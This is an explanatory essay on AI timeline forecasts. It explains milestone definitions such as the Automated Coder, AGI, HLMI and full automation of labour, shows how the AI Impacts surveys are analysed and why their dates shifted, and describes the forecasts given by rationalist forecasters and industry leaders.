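# When AI will match or replace human workers: what technologists and rationalist forecasters have expected, and how their dates have moved

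## What an AI timeline is, which milestones it dates, and who gives one

An AI timeline is a person's or group's probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone, such as the ability to do every job people now do. AI researchers, company heads and specialist forecasters all publish timelines, and their dates lie up to a century apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed AI researchers in autumn 2023, and their pooled answers gave a 50% chance that machines could take over every human occupation by 2116. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that an expert panel in spring 2026 put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small research group that forecasts AI, expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher"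 in 2027, according to its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

These dates are for three different machines. The survey's 2116 is for machines that could replace surgeons and truck drivers as well as accountants. The panel's 2050 is for a system that outdoes strong professionals at desk work, and the AI Futures Project's 2027 is for a system so good at one job, AI research, that a company could do without human researchers. The gap is partly a matter of definitions, and one person could consistently believe all three dates. But it is also partly a real disagreement about the world, because people who expect the automated researcher soon tend to expect it to build the other machines soon afterwards.

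### A timeline is a distribution

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster divides 100 percentage points among the years in which some milestone might arrive. She gives 2% to 2027, 3% to 2028, 5% to 2029 and 6% to 2030, then 5%, 4%, 3% and 2% to the years 2031 to 2034. She gives 2% to each year from 2035 to 2044 and 1% to each year from 2045 to 2084. She leaves the last 10% for later dates and for never.

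Her mode, the single most likely year, is 2030, but she sees only a 16% chance that the milestone will arrive by the end of that year. Her median, the year by which she thinks it is 50% likely to have arrived, is 2044. Her 10th percentile is the end of 2029 and her 90th is the end of 2084. Any of these dates, which span 55 years, could fairly be given as her answer to when the milestone will arrive.

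Real timelines have the same lopsided shape, since a future event cannot happen before today but can happen arbitrarily late. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project and is known for early dates. At the time, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts, but he gave only a 27% chance of its happening by then. His median was 2030 and his 90th percentile was after 2050. Ord complains that most listeners would hear "four years" as "between three and five". Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland has a still longer range for full automation of coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) puts his 10th percentile at June 2027, his median at January 2030 and his 90th percentile at October 2070.

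Confusing the mode with the median has produced misleading headlines. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described, month by month, AI taking over its own development. 2027 was their modal year, and their medians were later. When the group published a new model some months afterwards, several newspapers compared that mode with the new model's output at median settings. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) points out that the displayed output also used Lifland's settings, not Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo had moved his date back, but measuring by how much requires comparing his earlier and later medians.

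A group's timeline combines its members' forecasts. In the 2023 survey, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The averaged curve for occupations crosses 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, which need not be the year a typical respondent had in mind.

### What a condition does to a date

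Many timelines are also conditional. Suppose the forecaster from the example sees a 40% chance that governments or companies will deliberately hold AI back, and thinks the milestone cannot come before 2045 if they do. The 30% probability she gives to the years up to 2034 then falls entirely within the 60% chance of no slowdown. Since 30% is half of 60%, her median "conditional on no slowdown" is the end of 2034, ten years earlier than her plain median, even though her opinions about what machines can do haven't changed.

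The AI Futures Project's 2027 is a date of this kind, because it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The group admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it had not been clear about this. Its supplementary notes had implied an allowance for slowdowns, while some members had assumed there would be none. Since August 2026, the group has forecast on the assumption that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, which makes comparisons with its older dates slightly imprecise.

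The panel's 2050 date depends on a different condition. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it does, and the answers came to a 50% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2065. For someone who held all those views, the overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional chance reached 62.5% (50% divided by 80%), in about 2057. This estimate is rough because the medians may come from different experts, but it shows that removing the condition makes the median several years later.

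People often call timelines "short" or "long", but the meanings of those words have shifted. Ord, citing an essay by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, notes that ten to twenty years was a short timeline before ChatGPT, and that many defenders of long timelines now give the same range. Terms with fixed bounds avoid this problem. A *decade-scale estimate* has a median within about 40 years of the date the forecaster gave it. A *century-scale estimate* has a median about 70 years or more after that date. A median between the two gets neither name. The panel's 2050, stated in 2026, is decade-scale, and the survey's 2116, stated in 2023, is century-scale. Kokotajlo's 2018 median, which Lifland later reconstructed as something like 2070, was about 52 years away, so it was neither.

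### The milestones

The table runs from the least demanding milestone to the most demanding, as far as a single order is possible.

| Milestone | What has to be true | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up using the AI | No |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | No |
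| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI is at human level across most cognitive work; each source sets its own threshold | Usually not |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | No |
| Full automation of labour (FAOL) | Machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
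| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
| Transformative AI | AI changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did | Not specified |

The order does not always hold towards the bottom. A superintelligence confined to a data centre could outthink everyone but be unable to do physical work such as fitting a boiler, so it would fall short of HLMI. Machines could also do every job slightly better than people without being *much* better than the best of them, and so fall short of superintelligence. Transformative AI has no proper place in the ranking, because it is defined by its effects on the world rather than by a level of skill.

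Two of the rows compare AI with people working without it, which is easy to misread. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) frames the Automated Coder as a choice between keeping the engineers and keeping the AI. A real company can keep both, and people working with AI may well do better than either alone, so a company could have an Automated Coder without dismissing any engineers. The same applies to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is compared with human researchers who have no AI to help them.

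The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines these terms with numbers. An Automated Coder, using 5% of a company's computing power, must keep work moving as fast as an all-human coding staff would without AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher must also meet that standard and, with a further 1% of the computing power, match a staff of human researchers who all have the "research taste" of the company's best, meaning the ability to pick good directions, choose the right experiments and learn from the results. Top-Expert-Dominating AI must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months' preparation with a large technology company's resources. A superintelligence must be ahead of the best human by twice as much as the best human is ahead of the median professional.

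AGI is the least settled of these terms. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel a strict definition. A commercially available system must outperform the professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, and must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, uses a looser definition, under which machines can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. The definition on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, includes robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* objects that this requirement makes the definition too strict, and that it is also too loose because a system could meet it without being able to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas. The AI Futures Project has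 more or less given up on the term and keeps "AGI" as a vague label for its whole set of milestones. Ord is more forgiving, and compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Climbers cannot say at which step they entered the cloud, but the word was useful when they planned the route.

The survey's respondents put FAOL about seventy years after HLMI, which is puzzling because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Both definitions leave open whether the "human workers" are average ones or the best.

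People who have the same machine in mind may still be dating different events. The survey asked when full automation would be *feasible*, whether or not anyone adopts it. The panel's AGI has to be on the market, and most of the panelists have to agree that it is AGI, which could take time. A Superhuman AI Researcher could exist inside one company for months before outsiders hear of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, lists other events that people have in mind when they give a date: the first big effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover by AI, and the death of everyone. Dates for these events are not comparable with dates for AGI.

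### A hard case: research mathematics without the office work

A model like the best ones of late 2026 can test these definitions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes frontier models as already superhuman at mathematics. It also reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, a leading AI company, claims to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's model, Claude. Suppose that such a model still fails at some ordinary office work, such as by losing track of a month-long purchasing job or sending out the wrong version of a contract.

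The supposition is plausible. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI inside OpenAI and Google handles much shorter tasks than the well-known benchmark charts suggest. Those charts plot a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, and real work is messier. Naam's evidence is about research tasks, though, so it applies to purchasing and contracts only by analogy.

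The model does not reach HLMI, because clerks still do one kind of task better, and a single exception is enough to rule it out. It would not reach FAOL even if it did office work perfectly, because it cannot do a surgeon's job.

The panel's definition of AGI lets a system fail at up to a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. The limit applies to every occupation separately, so a model that fails at a fifth of the work in a single desk job does not qualify. The definition of Top-Expert-Dominating AI has a similar allowance, for 5% of remote jobs. A great many occupations involve keeping track of a long job and of the right document, so the model very probably meets neither definition, in which case it isn't superintelligence either. Price could also disqualify it. Mother Jones reports that many OpenAI employees use AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day, and a system that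 needed that much to replace one ordinary professional would exceed the panel's limit on cost.

But the model might pass on a looser reading of AGI, as human level across *most* cognitive work. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* arguing that the frontier AI of the day already qualified as AGI. People who say AGI is here and people who say it is decades off can therefore agree about everything the same machine can do.

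*Coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, is a better guide to whether the model is an Automated Coder than the theorems or the contracts. In August 2026 Kokotajlo put it at about 2 and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to about 20, so by that estimate the milestone was still some way off. A Superhuman AI Researcher needs research taste as well as coding skill, and skill at proofs is weak evidence of skill at choosing experiments. So as far as anyone can tell, the model doesn't meet this milestone either. A successor could meet it and still send out the wrong contracts, because the definition doesn't include office work.

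The remaining milestone, transformative AI, can't be identified from a model's test results. Ord's rough markers for it include a doubling of the global rate of technological progress, or half of all people becoming permanently unemployable. A machine that was excellent at science but very bad at administration might conceivably bring about the first.

### Who gives timelines

*Technologists* are people who research, build or sell computing technology. They make up two of the groups whose dates get the most attention, one of which is published AI researchers. Those in the 2023 survey had all published peer-reviewed work in the previous year at one of six leading conferences and journals. They know the technology at first hand, but Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, warn that being skilled at AI research does not make someone skilled at forecasting. The AI Futures Project doubts that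 most experts have thought much about AGI dates.

Company leaders and prominent engineers are the other group of technologists. They see systems before the public does, but they also have products to sell and investors to please. According to FutureSearch, most famous people in AI make no specific predictions, and those who do rarely update them. Anthropic, an exception, told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, which it defined as including intellectual ability at the level of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* identifies no other AI company with an official timeline and expresses scepticism about this one.

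*Rationalist forecasters* come from the community around the website LessWrong and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The community began on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2006 to write about errors in human reasoning and how to avoid them. Yudkowsky's posts became the core of LessWrong in 2009. Readers picked up the habit of stating beliefs as probabilities and applied it to superintelligence, which Yudkowsky had long worried about. Their forecasts have explicit percentages, published models and dated revisions, so they are much easier to check than a chief executive's.

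The group is also small, as Mother Jones notes. Two of its most influential people on AI risk, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, are married to each other. Lifland has said that he used to discount early dates from people in AI safety because he thought believing in early dates was part of what drew them to the subject. Still, they don't all agree on dates. When the AI Futures Project moved its date for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of that at somewhat under 50%.

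*Superforecasters* earned their name in tournaments by accurately predicting elections, wars and other events months or a few years ahead. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting technology decades ahead. Superforecasters are a separate group from the rationalists, though some people belong to both.

Some well-known forecasts don't come from any single one of these groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, so its date of 2050 doesn't represent the views of AI researchers alone. Metaculus takes forecasts from anyone who signs up, and 80,000 Hours suspects that the site's AI questions attract people who are unusually keen on AI.

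Individuals also move between these groups or disagree with their own. When Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022, his median was already 2029, so his early dates did not begin with what he saw inside the company. Christiano, a rationalist by background, now sits on OpenAI's board. Hanson, who helped found the rationalists' first blog, has argued for years that machines able to do all human work are much further off than most of its readers came to believe.

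## Surveys of AI researchers: machines that do every task by the 2040s, every job automatable only around 2100 or later

Most AI researchers, unlike company heads and forecasters, give a date only when asked. There were small polls in 2009 and 2011, but the best-known early survey is *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who wrote to 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and heard back from 170. They asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this by 2040. Among those who replied from the hundred most-cited AI authors, the median was 2050, so people usually quote the result as "2040 to 2050". About two-fifths of the 170 were attendees of AGI conferences, who presumably think AGI more achievable than other researchers do.

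Since 2016 the main source has been a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. The group writes to every researcher it can find an address for who published at leading AI conferences in a recent year. It drew on two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and has drawn on five conferences and a journal since 2023. It has kept its questions nearly constant. Almost all the questions in 2022 were identical to those of 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

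The fourth and latest survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the date for HLMI (every task) had come forward to 2042 and the date for FAOL (every occupation) was 2098.

Other researchers ran surveys in between, each with its own definition. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, asked when machines could do most professions, much as Müller and Bostrom had. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked people at three AI conferences when machines could do various percentages of the tasks people are paid to do. Baobao Zhang and colleagues followed up the 2016 survey in 2019 but reworded many of its questions.

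| Survey | Respondents (response rate) | What machines must be able to do | 50% date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 (most-cited authors: 2050) | 27 (37) |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 (21%) | Every task | 2061 | 45 |
| | | Every occupation | 2136 | 120 |
| Walsh, 2017 | 200 AI researchers | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2061 | 44 |
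| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | People at three AI conferences | 99% of paid human tasks | 2068 | 50 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 (20%) | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 | 41 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 (17%) | Every task | 2060 | 38 |
| | | Every occupation | 2164 | 142 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Every task | 2047 | 24 |
| | | Every occupation | 2116 | 93 |
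| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 (10%) | Every task | 2042 | 18 |
| | | Every occupation | 2098 | 74 |

The last column shows the wait, which is the forecast date minus the year of the survey. Between 2016 and 2022 the date for machines to do every task barely moved, from 2061 to 2060, but six years had passed, so the wait shrank by seven years. From 2016 to 2024 it shrank by 27 years, 8 because time passed and 19 because the forecast date moved earlier.

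The date for every occupation moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in a little over a year, and another 18 years earlier by the end of 2024, which brought it just inside the present century. At 74 years ahead, it is still narrowly a century-scale estimate, while the date for every task has been decade-scale since 2022. AI researchers answering the same questionnaire have therefore given both kinds of estimate in three surveys in a row.

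The surveys of 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2022 in the table all give a date of 2060 or 2061, although Walsh asked about a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical person, and AI Impacts asked about one that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Walsh's machine should arrive much sooner. The samples differed, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but it may also mean that respondents date "human-level AI" in general and don't pay much attention to the definition they are given.

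### What changed between 2022 and 2023

The most quoted survey is the one Grace and colleagues ran for AI Impacts in October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. The pooled answers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, compared with 2029 and 2060 in the 2022 survey. The 50% date for automating every occupation moved up from 2164 to 2116.

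A change in the sample doesn't explain the shift. The 2023 survey added four venues, but the 58% of respondents who had published at the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else. Grace and colleagues also tested the change among respondents who had named years for fixed probabilities, and found that random variation would very rarely produce such a large shift for either tasks or occupations.

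The answers about particular skills moved much less. The survey included 39 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a new song that could pass for Taylor Swift's, or building a payment website from scratch. Respondents estimated when each would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. They gave 33 of the 39 at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Of the 32 milestones that appeared in identical form in 2022, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. Compared with 2016, 15 of the 18 original tasks had moved later.

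Part of this contrast is arithmetic, because a milestone expected in eight years can't move thirteen years closer. But if researchers had worked out the date when machines could do every task from their dates for individual tasks, it is hard to see why the overall date would move so much earlier while a third of the individual dates moved later. It seems more likely that the year of ChatGPT changed their general sense of how fast AI was progressing. That sense may be well founded, and may even be a better guide than their forecasts for individual tasks such as laundry, but it is not a calculation, even though a date as precise as 2047 can make it look like one.

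### How thousands of answers become one date

Half of the respondents see three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and estimate how many years from now the milestone will be that likely to have happened. The other half see three periods, usually 10, 20 and either 40 or 50 years, and estimate the probability that the milestone will happen within each. Each person therefore supplies three points on a graph of probability against time, rather than a single year such as 2047.

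Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers of the 2023 survey. Among people who named years for HLMI, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Suppose that one person gave exactly these three answers. To turn them into a full timeline, AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that starts at zero today, rises, and levels off towards 100%. Two numbers fix its form, a "shape" and a "scale". The computer tries different pairs and keeps the one that minimises

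(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²,

where each p is a probability the respondent gave, t is the matching number of years, and F(t) is the height of the curve at that time. For this respondent, a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years do very well. The curve gives 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 years and 88% at 50 years.

The curves fit other respondents' answers badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't in general pass through three points. Adamczewski describes a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fit had reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in several thousand. He tried more flexible curves that pass exactly through all three points, and the pooled dates hardly changed.

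AI Impacts then averages the respondents' curves, taking the mean of their probabilities for each calendar year. The headline date is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%.

Averaging the years directly doesn't work, because nothing limits how large an answer can be. The median respondent said it would take 70 years for every occupation to be 50% likely to be automatable, but the mean answer was about 784,000 years because a few people entered enormous numbers. No single respondent can shift an average of probabilities that much, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

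Averaging probabilities, though, can produce a curve that rises too early and levels off too soon to match any one person's forecast. In a made-up group of three, the members give full automation by 2050 chances of 90%, 5% and 1%, and by 2150 chances of 100%, 95% and 10%. The average for 2050 is 32%, far above two of the three forecasts, because one enthusiast raises it. The average for 2150 is 68%, well below two of the three, because one sceptic lowers it.

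The real curves have the same shape. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the curve for every task reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. The curve for every occupation reaches 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110, six years earlier than the published 2116, but it doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Few respondents can have had that year in mind. The date is so late because a substantial minority thinks full automation is extremely remote, and the average can't get near 100% until their probabilities rise too.

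Adamczewski compared the probabilities of full automation by 2080 and by 2100 from each respondent's curve, and found one large cluster near zero and another near certainty. The published date of 2116 comes soon after those years and is roughly where the two groups balance. Respondents' disagreement about tasks is less extreme and doesn't split them into two groups.

Adamczewski takes the median respondent's probability for each year instead of the average, and he also merges the questions about tasks and occupations. His combined curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. He has very low confidence that the median is the better method, and chose it partly for convenience, since taking the median of the years or of the probabilities gives the same result. Both versions use the same survey answers, so it is unclear how much of the headline result reflects the respondents' opinions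 and how much reflects the statistician's choices.

Among respondents who named a year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be 50% likely, about 15% said 7 years or less and about 15% said 50 years or more, so the middle 70% of raw answers ran from 2030 to 2073. For the automation of every occupation, the middle 70% ran from 20 to 200 years, or from 2043 to 2223. On Adamczewski's combined measure, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

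The published graphs can obscure how much researchers disagree. The shaded band around the average shows how precisely the survey estimated the average opinion. It is narrower for 2023 than for 2022 because nearly four times as many people took part, and Grace and colleagues warn that this does not mean researchers agree more.

### Asking for a year and asking for a chance

According to Grace and colleagues, respondents asked to name a year for each probability gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, by 2040. Those asked to name a probability for each period reached 50% at 34 years, in 2057. Respondents got one of the two wordings at random, so the wording must account for the difference. The headline date of 2047 is a compromise between the two forecasts.

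The raw answers show the same thing without any curve fitting. The median respondent asked for a year gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years. The median respondent asked for a probability gave it only a 30% chance within 20 years, and 50% within 40.

The way a question is asked affects answers to narrower questions too. Adamczewski compared two groups' answers about when machines could replace shop assistants. Among people asked for the chance of this by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Among people asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

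Why this happens isn't clear. The periods in the question may serve as a hint. Respondents who are asked for probabilities at 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that these are sensible times to expect such a thing and save some probability for the last one, a hint they wouldn't get if asked to name a year. The effect appeared in 2016, 2022 and 2023, in the same direction each time.

The choice of wording affects comparisons between surveys less than the dates themselves, since each survey uses both wordings. In 2023 even the half given the wording that produces later dates expected HLMI in 34 years, sooner than the 37 years the 2022 survey reported for both halves together. So the move towards earlier dates is real. But the 17-year gap between the wordings is larger than the 13-year revision that made the news. Grace and colleagues conclude that if a seemingly unimportant change of wording makes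 this much difference, even the average answer to any one question is not an accurate guide to the truth.

### Why jobs come 69 years after tasks

The largest discrepancy is between the dates for the two milestones. HLMI should bring full or nearly full automation, but the 2023 respondents put the two 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why.

The gap between the two dates has persisted across surveys. It was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. It has narrowed since 2022 only because both dates have moved closer to the present. Relative to the time until HLMI, though, the gap has grown. Full automation was about 2.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2016 and about four times as far away in 2024.

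Differences between the respondents don't explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates. In 2023, AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the 1,714 people who dated HLMI and the 774 who dated FAOL should hold similar opinions. The gap also appears whether the survey asks for a year or a chance, although that choice changes each date a great deal. People who named years gave medians of 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. People who named chances gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years and FAOL a 2% chance.

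A more promising explanation is the questions that came first. Before dating the automation of all occupations, respondents had to date the automation of four particular jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then had to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to go, and date that as well. Someone who has just thought of such a job will naturally use it to date full automation. The question about every task had no such lead-in, so respondents may have pictured a broad range of ordinary tasks and forgotten the hardest one.

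If so, the later date might be more carefully considered, because "every" includes the hardest case. It might also be more distorted, because people who have spent a minute on a single vivid example tend to give it too much weight. A survey could test whether the order of the questions causes the gap by asking a random half of respondents the FAOL question without any lead-in, having another group name the hardest *task* before dating HLMI, and checking whether the gap closes.

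The instructions also differed. For HLMI, respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but the occupations question didn't include this assumption, so they may have allowed for wars or economic collapse only when answering about occupations. In Adamczewski's rerun, the tasks curve reaches 80% in 2110, the same year the occupations curve reaches 50%. For the missing assumption to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to see a nearly 40% chance that some disaster will hold off automation until at least 2110, since 50% is five-eighths of 80%. A 10% chance is easier to believe, and it would delay the 50% date to the point where the tasks curve reaches about 56%, roughly a decade after 2047. The missing assumption therefore probably explains only a small part of the gap.

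Perhaps researchers think of an occupation as more than a set of tasks. An accountant does sums and fills in forms, but also remembers what a client said last spring, notices when something looks wrong, and takes the blame for mistakes. A machine might do each listed task well and still be unable to do the whole job. Strictly, this doesn't explain the gap between the two dates, because noticing when something looks wrong is also a task, and HLMI covers all tasks. But respondents may well have taken "task" to mean the sort of thing that AI researchers build tests for.

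Researchers may be thinking of research problems like their own when they date "every task", and of workplaces when they date "every occupation". Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own branch of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. At that pace, with no acceleration, the median respondent's field would reach human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. This evidence is only suggestive, since reaching human level in one branch of AI is a much smaller achievement than reaching it in all of them.

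Finally, some respondents may have estimated when automation will be adopted, although both questions ask when it will be feasible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, makes this mistake when it describes the FAOL estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". If specialists can misread the definition while reviewing it, researchers filling in a survey can too. The mistake also seems easier to make about occupations, because "full automation of labor" suggests people losing their jobs, while "every task" does not.

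AI Impacts did test for misreadings by having people take the survey while saying aloud what they thought each question meant, according to its *FAQ* on its methods. That should have caught the worst confusions, but it can't show how common subtler ones were among the 774 people who gave dates. A survey could settle whether respondents' dates included time for adoption by asking both when machines *could* do every job and when they *would*.

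Of these explanations, the lead-in about the last job to be automated seems the most likely to have a large effect, though that is a judgement from the form of the questions, not a finding. The gap does show that most researchers don't have a settled opinion about complete automation. They come up with a date when they see the question, and the details of the question shift it by decades. Selective newspaper coverage makes this worse. Adamczewski found that the date for tasks has had far more coverage than the date for occupations, although the survey gave the two equal prominence. A reader who has seen only "2047" has seen the earlier of two dates that are hard to reconcile. The shift to earlier dates between 2022 and 2023 is better supported than either date, since it appears for both tasks and occupations.

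### Who answered, and how old the answers are

In 2023, 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, compared with 4% in a similarly large survey by another team. If those who took part were unusually excited or worried about AI, the survey's dates would be skewed. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by offering payment, sending many reminders, and describing the subject in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit because they disliked the questions.

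AI Impacts also looked up details of many people who hadn't replied, to see how they differed from those who had. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate, but they make up only around a tenth of the researchers contacted, so this could not have changed the results much. People who did their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average. In every survey, they have expected HLMI significantly sooner than people who studied in North America, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the date slightly earlier.

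Only 7.6% of respondents reported having thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, which doesn't support the common suspicion that most of them had a long-standing interest in superintelligence. The low share is also something of a weakness in the survey, because more than nine in ten respondents were giving dates for something they had not thought about extensively.

AI Impacts ran a stronger check on its estimates of the risk of human extinction. When it excluded everyone who had thought more than a little about the social effects of such machines, the median estimate stayed the same. This is good evidence about the risk estimates but doesn't directly test the dates. A comparison of backgrounds can't rule out that respondents and non-respondents of the same age, sex and country hold different opinions.

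Participation fell further in the fourth survey. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, then kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio also says that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented. Those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts takes its names, so the survey is most likely to miss the people closest to the strongest systems. If they expect faster progress than academics do, the survey's dates are later than the field as a whole would give.

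The answers also predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, because researchers gave them in October 2023 and December 2024. At least one expectation from 2023 has dated badly. That group thought AI would write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems, but by 2026 Mother Jones was describing the best models as superhuman at mathematics. Researchers would very likely give earlier dates now, as they have in each new survey since 2022. It is hard to guess how much earlier, because the forecast for tasks moved up by 13 years between one survey and the next, and then by 5 years in the survey after that.

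A small poll from October 2026 gives a rough idea of current opinion. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that the online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Some 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. Only 4% thought it impossible. Yet 52% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

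These figures can't go in the table with the others because Cybernews used a looser definition of AGI: a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. That leaves out physical work, doesn't require *every* task and sets no limit on cost. The survey also had only 103 respondents, so a few dozen different people could have changed the result. But the AI Impacts dates of 2047 and 2042 have to be read with their timing in mind, because respondents gave them in 2023 and 2024, before they had seen machines that more than a fifth of a group of researchers would call generally intelligent.

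## What company leaders and prominent engineers have said

Survey respondents give a year and a probability for a defined milestone. Company heads mostly talk about dates in interviews, essays and letters to governments, where nobody requires them to define the milestone or give a year or a probability. A statement counts as a forecast only if it includes a date, a probability and a milestone clear enough that people could later agree whether it had been reached. Readers also need to know when the speaker made it. "Five to ten years" meant 2030 to 2035 in mid-2025 and 2031 to 2036 in January 2026, so anyone who keeps repeating the phrase is pushing the predicted date later.

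Some well-known statements are too vague to test easily. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, claims that superintelligence is "in sight", as Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports, but it's hard to think of an event that would prove him wrong.

### The 2018 interviews

The best early collection of dates from prominent people is *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of interviews by the technology writer Martin Ford. He asked 23 of them for the year by which AGI, or human-level AI, would be at least 50% likely. Eighteen answered and five declined. The average answer was 2099, 81 years after the book was published.

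Most of the people Ford interviewed would give their guesses only anonymously. SIDO Lyon's *When AI Experts Predict AGI Achievement* lists Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Jeff Dean of Google among those interviewed, but because their guesses from 2018 are anonymous, nobody can compare them with what the two have said since. The two people who spoke on the record gave the earliest and latest dates. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist and a director of engineering at Google, said 2029, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot maker iRobot, said 2200. According to Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018), Brooks called Kurzweil's date "nonsense" and expected the machines of 2029 to be about as smart as a mouse.

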